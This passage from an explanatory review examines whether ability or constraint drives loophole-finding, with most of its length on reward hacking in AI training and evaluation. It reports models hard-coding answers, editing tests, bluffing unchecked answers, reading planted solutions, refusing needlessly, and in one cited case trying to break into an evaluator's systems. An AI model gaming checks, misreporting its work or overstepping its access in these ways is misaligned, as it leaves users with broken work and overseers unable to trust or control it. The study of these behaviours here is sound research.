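However, a difference between age groups may not reflect intelligence, because eight-year-olds also know more words than five-year-olds and have had more practice with parents. To support claim B, children with higher intelligence scores would have to find more loopholes than others of the same age, and the published accounts don't report that they did. The age difference can also be reversed, as it was when young children made an irregular language regular more often than adults did.

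Skill at exploiting loopholes may not carry over to machines either. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues point out that a person who exploits a loophole understands what the other person wants but chooses a different reading of the request. They caution that AI behaviour may resemble this only superficially.

### Creativity and cheating

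Some psychologists have asked whether creative people are more willing to break rules. In 2012 Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported that people with more creative personalities cheated more in an experiment, and that creativity predicted cheating better than intelligence did. In 2014 Gino and Scott Wiltermuth reported that cheating also made people more creative afterwards.

Neither paper is safe to rely on. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the 2014 paper in 2023 because of problems with its data. Another journal had already retracted a different paper by Gino, Ariely and three colleagues because one of its experiments used fabricated data. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data. None of this proves that the 2012 results are wrong, but independent researchers need to confirm them before they can count for or against claim B.

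Even sound results of this kind would be weak evidence about inventiveness. In most cheating experiments, people can cheat by reporting a better score than they earned, which takes willingness but hardly any ingenuity.

### Brain size and innovation in animals

Animals can't take IQ tests, so biologists often use brain size as a rough stand-in for general ability when comparing species. In 2002 Simon Reader and Kevin Laland searched the literature on primates and counted 533 reports of innovation, along with hundreds of reports of tool use and of animals learning from each other. Species with larger "executive" brain regions (the neocortex and striatum) had more reported innovations, even after accounting for how closely the species were related and how much researchers had studied each one.

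The reports came mostly from observers who happened to see something new, so they share some weaknesses with the stories about evolved circuits. An observer who already thinks chimpanzees are clever may be quicker to call their behaviour innovative. Correcting for the number of studies doesn't remove that bias.

In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every animal the same kind of task. They gave each of 140 zoo carnivores, from 39 species, a metal puzzle box with food inside, sized to suit the animal. About a third of the animals opened the box. Bears did best, with a success rate of about 70%, and none of the mongooses or meerkats succeeded. Species with large brains for their body size opened the box more often.

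This is better evidence of a link between brain size and problem-solving, but an animal's success could have other explanations. A persistent animal makes more attempts, so it can succeed without having better ideas. A bear's paws and strength may also suit a latch better than a mongoose's do, even if the box is the right size for each animal. Benson-Amram and colleagues found that a measure of manual dexterity didn't predict success, but one measure can't capture every difference in body form.

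The earlier hyena experiment also suggests that zoo animals may not be typical of their species, so the ranking could partly reflect how well each species adapts to captivity. With fewer than four animals per species on average, one unusually bold or timid animal could also change a species' result considerably.

Brain size is an indirect measure of intelligence. To test claim B fairly, researchers would have to give the same animals a range of other problems and check whether the animals that solved them also opened the box.

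### Creativity scores of AI models

General ability is easier to compare across AI models, because researchers can test them all on the same benchmarks. Three studies from 2025 suggest that models' creativity scores don't reliably rise with general ability.

Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta gave 14 language models the Alternate Uses Task and a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. They found no improvement in creativity scores over the previous 18 to 24 months, even though models had become much better at mathematics and programming in that time. On the Alternate Uses Task, every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers were as good as the top 10% of human answers.

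*LiveIdeaBench*, by Kai Ruan and colleagues, tested how well more than 40 models could propose scientific ideas from a single keyword. General benchmark scores poorly predicted which models did well. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small model, scored about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, despite being well behind it on general ability.

In *NoveltyBench*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested whether 20 models could give several different good answers to the same request. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family.

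These results count against a simple version of claim B, but the tests have serious limits. Other language models scored the ideas in *LiveIdeaBench*, and those models may give higher scores to ideas like their own. Variety is only one part of creativity, and a model that gives the same excellent answer every time scores badly on it. Developers often train models to give reliable answers, which could reduce variety without making the models worse at solving hard problems in new ways.

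Fluency is an even weaker measure of creativity for a model than for a person, because a model can easily list hundreds of uses for a brick. Its training data probably also contains many published answers to that question. Newer models have since surpassed all the ones in these studies, so the relationship between creativity scores and intelligence may be different now.

### Tests without an obstacle

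Almost none of this research measures whether more able learners find more workarounds under constraint. The Alternate Uses Task gives people neither a goal nor an obstacle. The puzzle box has a goal, but opening the latch is the intended solution rather than a workaround. A child who uses a loophole faces an obstacle, but it is a parent's instruction rather than a shortage of information or materials.

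The candle puzzle is closer to what claim B requires, because people have to use a box of tacks as a shelf. Researchers could measure people's intelligence on unrelated tasks, then give them a set of such problems in two versions, one with the usual tool and one without it. If the more intelligent people did better by the same amount in both versions, intelligence would be helping them solve problems in general. A larger advantage without the tool would suggest that intelligence especially helps people work around its absence.

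## Training experiments that vary an agent's size, senses and reward

With AI agents, researchers can make the kind of comparison needed for the candle puzzle by shrinking an agent's network or degrading what it observes while keeping everything else the same. In the experiments below, they also trained agents on rewards they knew were flawed, to see whether more limited agents hack more.

Larger agents hacked more in some of these experiments and less in others. The difference seems to depend on whether the hack or the real task is harder to learn.

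### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: traffic on a road network, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. They then varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, and scored every agent on both the proxy and the true objective.

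For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly, at a size where the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In the clearest example, the agent controls a car waiting to join a motorway. The true objective is mainly to keep journeys short for everyone, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car join, which slows the other traffic a little, but larger networks stop the car so that it never joins.

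Suppose that 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If the waiting car joins and everybody slows to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stays still while the others drive at 100 km/h, the average is 95 km/h. Keeping the car stopped therefore raises the proxy reward, but the average journey takes much longer because the people in that car are stuck.

In the COVID simulation, the agent chose how strict the social distancing rules were, and one of the proxy rewards left out political cost. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before many people were in intensive care, and so kept intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment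 became more expensive overall.

Many people would prefer the larger agents' policies in both cases. These agents performed well on the proxy reward, and their policies count as hacks only because the true objective included a penalty that the proxy left out. The stopped car is better evidence of hacking because hardly anyone would want that outcome.

In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game's own score. Larger networks did better on the true objective because they flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level while the game ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

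A proxy can fail once an agent optimises it hard, even if it is positively correlated with the true reward. Average speed, the proxy in the merge task, was negatively correlated with the true reward, but the true reward also fell under proxies that were positively correlated with it.

### Agents with better senses

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of an agent's inputs. The COVID agent saw only test results, never the true number of infections. When the researchers tested more of the population at random, the agent had more accurate information about the epidemic, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

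Agents with poorer information therefore hacked slightly less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of information made learners hack.

The effect was small, though, and comes from one simulation with one flawed reward. It is also odd that better information didn't raise the proxy reward, which the agent was training to maximise. The true reward may have fallen because tightening the rules before hospitals fill up depends on early warning, which more testing provides. But then the agent should have gained something on the proxy too.

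Loosening two other limits, on control precision and training time, had similar effects. In the traffic simulation, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward as agents with coarser control, but less true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, more training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward. Making the networks larger did not lower true reward in that game.

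Limits on an agent's size, senses, actions and training time each reduced the harm from a flawed reward in at least one simulation. If this held generally, such limits would make agents both safer and less inventive.

### Larger models that hacked less

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for size. They trained four versions of a model that reads pictures and text, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each question came with a picture, and the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones.

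The models first learned from example answers, then from rewards. One reward, which the researchers call outcome-only, depended entirely on whether the response contained a refusal phrase, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition.

| Type of question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

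The main training set had 415 harmless questions, 234 risky ones and no ambiguous ones. On that mixture, a model that refused every question would get an average reward of 0.12 per question, compared with −0.12 for a model that answered every question. A model that could tell harmless questions from risky ones would average 2.04.

The researchers then used a much larger model to identify which responses were hacks, such as needless refusals or generic answers that ignored the picture. They repeated the experiment with an answer-aware reward, which also gave credit for using the same words as a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that were hacks.

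| Parameters | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

This is close to the experiment with four groups of robot arms, but it varies model size instead of the camera. Both the learner's limits and the flaw in the reward affected hacking, and each had less effect when the other was less severe. The better reward cut hacking by 17 percentage points in the smallest model and by 6 in the largest. Both rewards had flaws, so the experiment can't show whether small models would still hack with a sound reward.

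Almost all of the improvement under the outcome-only reward came between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Even at 32 billion, the judge preferred the answer the model gave before training with rewards in 54.9% of comparisons. The answer-aware reward lowered that figure to 26.4%.

Yao and colleagues also added ambiguous questions to both training and testing. Under the outcome-only reward, hacking rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the smallest model and from 33.2% to 39.3% in the next smallest. They attribute the rise to the reward, which gives a higher score for refusing an ambiguous question whatever the picture shows. But hacking also rose by 5.1 and 3.3 points in the same two models under the answer-aware reward, which gives a higher score for answering such questions. The difficulty of the questions probably contributed too, or the judge was less reliable on borderline cases.

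Ambiguity is only loosely an input constraint anyway. The models saw every picture in full, and the questions had no clear right answer.

A more serious weakness is that the judge counted any generic or irrelevant answer as a hack, whether the model was exploiting the reward or couldn't do better. Larger models usually give better answers, so some of the fall in "hacking" may be due to their greater competence.

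The researchers tried to address this by examining responses that earned more reward than the answer the model gave to the same question before it was trained with rewards. In several settings, hacks were especially common among these responses, which suggests that the reward encouraged them. But this check doesn't rule out that the earlier answer was already a hack. All the models, including the judge, also came from one family.

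### Coding models and a possible threshold

Size had the opposite effect when the hack required some understanding of software. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained models to solve programming contest problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and under 10% on a complete set.

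By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. The paper describes this as a threshold-like pattern, although three sizes are too few to show how sharp the change is or at what size it happens. Models from three families, all with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, hacked at rates of 45–50%, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one developer's training data.

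The researchers also asked each model about a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. They checked whether the model could tell that a program was wrong, predict that limited tests would accept it anyway, and explain why. The smallest model did all three in 10% of cases, compared with 62% at 7 billion parameters and 78% at 14 billion. The largest model showed these abilities before it began to hack often, which is some evidence that the smallest model hacked less because it didn't understand how.

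A model can understand a hack without using it. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 82% on these questions, the highest in the comparison, but its hacking rate was only 48%, lower than that of similar models. The paper suggests that safety training made it hack less.

Being able to do the real task didn't prevent hacking either. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests rose to 49% about halfway through training, then fell to 12% as it turned to hacks, which earned more reward. Its score on the flawed tests reached 86%.

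Partway through training, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones, and hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 training steps. When they brought the flawed tests back 60 steps later, hacking returned to a sustained level in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so whether it hacked depended on the flaw in the reward, and it returned to hacking faster because of its earlier experience.

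### Which is harder, the hack or the task?

One explanation for most of these results is that reward training pushes a learner towards whichever behaviour gets the most reward, out of those it can manage. This is an interpretation, and none of the experiments in the three papers was designed to test it. If a hack is too hard for small learners, hacking will rise with ability. If the hack is easy and the real task is hard, small learners will hack because they can do nothing better, and more able learners will hack less.

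Greater ability can reduce hacking only if the real task also earns at least as much reward as the hack. In the picture experiment, telling harmless questions from risky ones earned far more reward than refusing everything. The 14-billion-parameter coding model could solve only some of its problems honestly, so hacking earned it more reward.

Similarly, a small classifier relied on a spurious cue if it couldn't learn the true rule. But with a flawed reward, a small network may be unable to learn the hack either.

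The coding experiment fits the explanation best, because the researchers separately measured whether each model understood the hacks and whether it used them. The picture experiment also fits, because a model can refuse everything without understanding the pictures, but it has to understand a picture to recognise that it is risky.

Yao and colleagues tested the explanation harder in a further experiment. They gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal, took a point away for most other responses, and gave nothing for a good answer. This made the hack as easy as possible and left no incentive to do the real task, so if the explanation is right, size should make little difference.

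Model size made little difference to hacking under two of the three training algorithms the researchers tried. As the models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with one algorithm and at 67–68% with another. With the third, it fell from 67.2% to 45.5%, which the explanation doesn't predict. The researchers think the third algorithm helps larger models keep producing varied responses.

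The results of Pan and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Tightening COVID rules early plausibly requires more skill than reacting late, but stopping a car is about the simplest thing a driver can do. The explanation works for the merge only if small networks had trouble discovering that stopping raises the reward, and the only evidence of such trouble is that they didn't stop. Researchers could avoid this circular argument by training a small network to copy the large one's behaviour. If the small network learned the behaviour easily and kept it when trained on average speed, the difficulty was in finding the hack, not in carrying it out.

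### When bluffing needs no skill

A later experiment, in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), varied a model's ability at the real task more directly. It studied rewards given for an answer nobody checks. For example, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "correct", it gets a fixed reward b, even if the program has a bug. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it gets r only if a checker confirms the failure.

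On a program with a bug, saying "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest attempt succeeds with some probability p, so it pays p · r on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

p · r > b

The bluff takes no ability at all, so this is an extreme case of an easy hack. Ability matters only by raising p.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. None of the runs that started with p · r above b ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked answer.

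In one logic-puzzle set-up, the reward for a checked answer was 1.39 times the reward for a bluff. The model succeeded in 66% of its honest attempts, so the average reward for honesty was only 0.92 times that for bluffing, and the model did not stay mostly honest in any of three runs. Extra training raised its success rate to 77%, which increased that ratio to 1.07. With the rewards for checked answers and bluffs unchanged, the model stayed mostly honest in all three runs.

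The extra training also made the model better at recognising when the unchecked answer was right, so its higher success rate may not be the only cause of the difference. But the size of the network stayed the same, so two learners with the same capacity can respond differently to the same flawed reward. Bottman and Oblomkov note that the effect of ability in their experiments "runs the other way" from the one Pan and colleagues found.

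A control experiment separated the effect of improving ability from that of average reward. The researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, so practice could no longer increase the reward for honest attempts. They ran nine pairs of runs in which bluffing initially brought slightly or much more reward than honesty. All nine models trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. Five of the nine trained with the real checker stayed or became mostly honest, because they improved quickly enough for honesty to bring more reward than bluffing.

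Simply increasing the reward for honest answers has limits. When honest attempts earned three times as much reward as bluffs, two coding models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy. All of these models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

### Fewer examples and other complications

The same reasoning can explain why limiting a learner's inputs sometimes increases hacking and sometimes reduces it. Less COVID testing may have made the hack harder, while a shortage of training examples could harm the real task more than the hack.

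Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to persuade the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further, hacking developed faster, presumably because the judge was easier to fool. The gap between reward on training problems and reward on new problems was smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from an automatic check of the answers. Skill at persuading a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics does. If so, a shortage of training examples would harm the model's mathematics more than its persuasion.

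*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested released models and found less hacking on larger datasets, which it attributes to honest solutions being easier to find with more data.

This is the best evidence here that an input constraint can increase reward hacking. But it doesn't suggest that a shortage of data makes models more inventive, because a smaller dataset may only make the intended solution harder to find while leaving the hack as easy as before.

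Size sometimes makes no difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, with a weak model marking each answer against a checklist. They measured the share of newly awarded points that three stronger judges all rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a better marker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

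The weak marker often gave full credit for an answer that met only part of a requirement. Models of every size could presumably write such answers, so the result fits the explanation. But almost any result would fit if we judged how hard a hack is only after seeing which models used it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found less hacking on a harder set of programming problems and attributed this to the hacks being harder to carry out. But honest solutions are also harder to find on harder problems, which should encourage hacking. To predict the result, researchers would have to measure the two difficulties separately, for example by training one group of models only on the hack and another only on the task.

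The same paper reports that cheating began around when models stopped improving at the real task or started getting worse at it. As the explanation implies, a model has more to gain from a hack when it can no longer improve at the real task. But where performance on that task fell, the cheating may have been the cause.

Comparisons of size also depend on how researchers train the models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analysed 325 training runs on coding problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of a model's responses. Models that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point than models that rarely did.

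The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the size of the training updates all affected when hacking took over, even for the same starting model. A better order of the same problems let training run 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings. If researchers train each size once, with one order of problems, and stop at a fixed step, they may stop one model just before hacking takes over and another just after, and mistake the difference for an effect of size.

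## Tests of reward hacking in released AI models

Researchers testing a released model can change the task, since they can't change how the model was trained. They build in an opportunity to cheat and count how often the model takes it. They can then make the task harder or impossible to complete honestly, or block access to whatever the cheat relies on, and see how the count changes.

### Fewer guesses and bigger jobs

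In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system to a collection of text-based games. Among the ordinary files, they planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the solution or a copy of the game's code with an exploitable bug. Their software records whenever a model reads the solution or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether it cheated.

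In one of the games, Wordle, the player guesses a five-letter word and learns from each guess which letters are right. The researchers cut the number of guesses in steps from six to two. They also made the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks and a sliding-tile puzzle harder by shuffling it more. Five models played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty.

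Having fewer guesses is partly an input constraint, because each guess brings feedback. But hacking also rose when disks were added, which takes no information away from the player. In all three games, honest play became less likely to succeed, while cheating stayed just as easy because looking through the files didn't use up a turn. The result is therefore about difficulty in general, and a shortage of feedback is only one cause of difficulty.

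The prompt told the models that they could use the file system, and in most of the experiments it didn't forbid them to read the solution. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Curiosity doesn't explain why hacking rose as Wordle games got shorter, but it might explain some of the rise as Tower of Hanoi puzzles got longer, since a longer puzzle gives a model more chances to look through the files.

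*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared standard and hard versions of tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The hard versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical success without cheating took 23 steps on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be significant on its own. The versions differed in so many ways that we can't tell how much the limits on time and memory contributed.

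### When no honest answer can pass

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with tests that the agents could read and edit. Nine problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers, while others broke the rules stated in the problem. The table shows how often each agent hard-coded answers, which means writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them.

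| Agent | Nine ambiguous problems | 145 clear problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 22.2% | 0% |

Codex's 44.4% is four of nine problems, and its 0.7% is one of 145, so these percentages are less precise than they look. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 30,000.

A more serious concern is that the researchers added two of the nine problems to the ambiguous group only while reviewing the agents' runs. An agent's cheating on a problem may have drawn their attention to its faulty tests. But even if Codex hacked both, moving them to the other group would leave hacking rates of 29% in the ambiguous group and 2% in the other.

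*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) consists entirely of coding tasks that are impossible by design. The researchers took problems from two standard coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was faulty. A model can therefore pass only by violating the instructions.

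GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of tasks from real software projects, each with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of contest problems altered in the same way. No honest program could pass either set, yet the rates differed widely, so the lack of an honest solution can't fully explain the cheating.

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on cheating. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest ones, which told it to stop and report faulty tests.

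Gabor and colleagues object that a user would arguably want a wrong test corrected, even if the instructions forbid it. This is a fair objection to counting every pass as a cheat, but it applies better to Anthropic's Claude models than to GPT-5. On the set where GPT-5 scored 76%, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models mostly left them alone and wrote programs that treated the tested cases as exceptions. Such programs leave the user with faulty software and no warning.

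Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This seems to contradict the Wordle experiment, but no honest program can pass an impossible version, however easy the original task was. A harder original task can still make cheating harder, because the model has to understand the software before it can find a way around the tests.

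Smaller reports also describe cheating on impossible tasks. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* found that four models often hacked an impossible version of a sorting task, even when the prompt prohibited hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set an impossible task by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage, but the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security. This case shows how far a model may go, but without a working version of the same test to compare, we can't tell whether the fault caused the behaviour.

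### Taking away what the hack needs

When Zhong and colleagues constrained the models' input by hiding the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero instead of rising. The models did worse on the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating, because tests also help with writing correct code.

Letting models read the tests but not change them kept most of that benefit. Cheating fell especially in Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing tests. Given that drop, the model can't have switched very often to other cheating methods still available to it, although we might expect it to have done so if limits made models inventive.

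Thaman likewise reduced hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring system and checking each step more strictly. The models completed about as many tasks as before, 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Security measures don't necessarily hamper honest work, provided that they remove only what a model doesn't need to complete the task honestly.

Zhong and colleagues also let models that found an error in the task ask for human help, which ended the task at once. On the set with contradictory tests, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an older OpenAI model. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Part of the effect may come from reminding models that a task can be faulty, but the result suggests that some models cheat largely because their only alternative is to keep failing.

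The effect of feedback is less consistent. Thaman linked jobs into chains of up to seven steps and found that hacking rose sharply when a chain reached the fifth step, the first where a model can't check its own work because the scoring uses hidden data. Longer chains also give a model more chances to cheat, but hacking didn't keep rising at the sixth and seventh steps, so the inability to check is a plausible cause.

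By contrast, giving models several attempts, with test results after each, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38% in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that showing coding agents more tests can either reduce or increase reward hacking. The agents worked on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. They could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task, but increased it by 25 points on a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run.

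As in the training experiments, the effect may depend on whether the information helps more with the real task or with the hack. A Wordle player with more guesses has a better chance of winning honestly. When the tests contradict the instructions, a program that follows the instructions can't pass however much feedback the model gets, but the model can learn from the feedback that honest attempts fail and which answers the tests accept.

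Models fairly reliably hack more when they can't complete a task honestly, although strict instructions or an option to stop can prevent much of this. Removing access to whatever the hack exploits reduces hacking, while limiting feedback can increase or reduce it. These results are not good evidence that constraints make models more inventive, because in most of the tests the models could cheat from the start, and the constraint only changed how likely they were to do so.

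### Do more capable models cheat more?

Published tests conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues report that stronger models generally do, and that GPT-5 both performed best and cheated most often. But they also found that newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite overall pattern, with larger gaps in weaker models. In a separate experiment, Gabor and colleagues compared models released at different times and found no significant trend in hacking, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear relationship between cheating and capability.

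Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games and report how often each model hacked and how often it won games in which it didn't hack. The two rates have a correlation of 0.33, so models that played better tended to hack slightly more. With only 12 models, though, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model, Google's gemma-4-31b-it, which won only 39.6% of its honest games and hacked in 9% of its runs. Without it, the correlation is 0.08, close to zero.

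Even the 0.33 may be too high, because the researchers measured a model's ability by its win rate in games where it didn't hack. If a model tends to hack in the games it finds hardest, the remaining games are easier, and its win rate in them overstates its ability.

How often a model hacks also depends on the opportunity, which averages don't show. The model o3 read the hidden solution in 29.1% of runs where it could, but it never read its opponent's secret instructions. Another model, glm-5.1, read hidden solutions 10% of the time and secret instructions 60% of the time. The same 12 models could have ranked differently on a different selection of games.

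### Ability and willingness

A model has to do three things to hack successfully. It has to find an opportunity, try to use it, and succeed:

successful hacking rate = chance of finding × chance of trying once found × chance of succeeding once tried

Suppose one model finds 90% of the opportunities to hack but tries to use only 10% of those. Another finds only 10% but tries to use 90% of those. If every attempt succeeds, both have a hacking rate of 9%, even though the more able model is mostly honest and the less able one cheats almost whenever it can.

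Finding a hack and succeeding with it depend largely on a model's ability, while trying it depends largely on the model's willingness. The tests combine ability and willingness in different ways, which helps explain why their results disagree.

| Test | What counts as hacking | How ability affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | A model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest |
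| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | A model that does poor but honest work looks like a cheat |
| Roth and colleagues | Reading a planted file, changing an opponent's prompt or using a planted bug | A model that never finds the opportunity looks honest |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or tampering with tests, even without success | A model that can solve the problem has less reason to cheat |

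In one hack that Zhao and colleagues found, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead wrote a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software directing the search kept the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

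Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. Weaker models made more mistakes of this kind, so the larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores mostly show that they were worse at building large programs.

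The test with contradictory instructions has the opposite bias. It counts only cheating attempts that pass the tests, but Gabor and colleagues observed Claude hard-coding some answers and still failing the visible tests. If weaker models fail at cheating more often, stronger models will seem to cheat more even if all models try equally often.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps better. In one of its tasks, a model must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the photograph's data includes a pointer to a file containing the answer. The paper counts trying to read the file as cheating, even unsuccessfully, but not merely noticing the pointer.

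On 69 matched examples, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and were also less likely to cheat after finding one. Being better at finding clues therefore explains only part of the newer models' higher cheating rates.

That doesn't prove that the newer models were more willing, because a model can ignore a clue simply because it doesn't understand the clue's use. The older models weren't consistently honest either. GPT-5 cheated every time in another task, which told models to factorise large numbers without using code.

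Finding the hack is evidently the main obstacle for some models. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games kept in memory. A model often needed several games to discover the hidden solution, but once it had hacked, it almost always hacked again. Two other models hacked every time when the prompt gave the solution's location, but never when they had to look for it. Those two apparently either would not search for the solution or could not find it.

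Willingness to take shortcuts is also hard to interpret, because a model may treat a shortcut as allowed by the task. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their hacks, often as the more efficient approach.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. In one task, Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein as a test of its own skill. The model wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened them in its next action.

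For claim B, this means that a model's hacking rate, whether high or low, is poor evidence of how intelligent it is. A model that finds a loophole but doesn't use it has shown as much insight in finding it as a model that does use it.

### What developers' training does to the trend

Training can change how often a model hacks without changing its size. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture, number of parameters and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, hacked in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. They completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap in hacking.

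Training can distort the correlation between success on the tasks and hacking, which is 0.26 across Thaman's 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the most successful and never hacked on the standard tasks. Thaman attributes such low rates to training for safety and helpfulness. Without those two models, the correlation rises to about 0.61. Leaving out models after seeing the results can't prove that ability causes hacking, but it does show that two capable models that don't hack can hide most of a trend among the rest.

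More recent figures have the same problem. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a hacking test with 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

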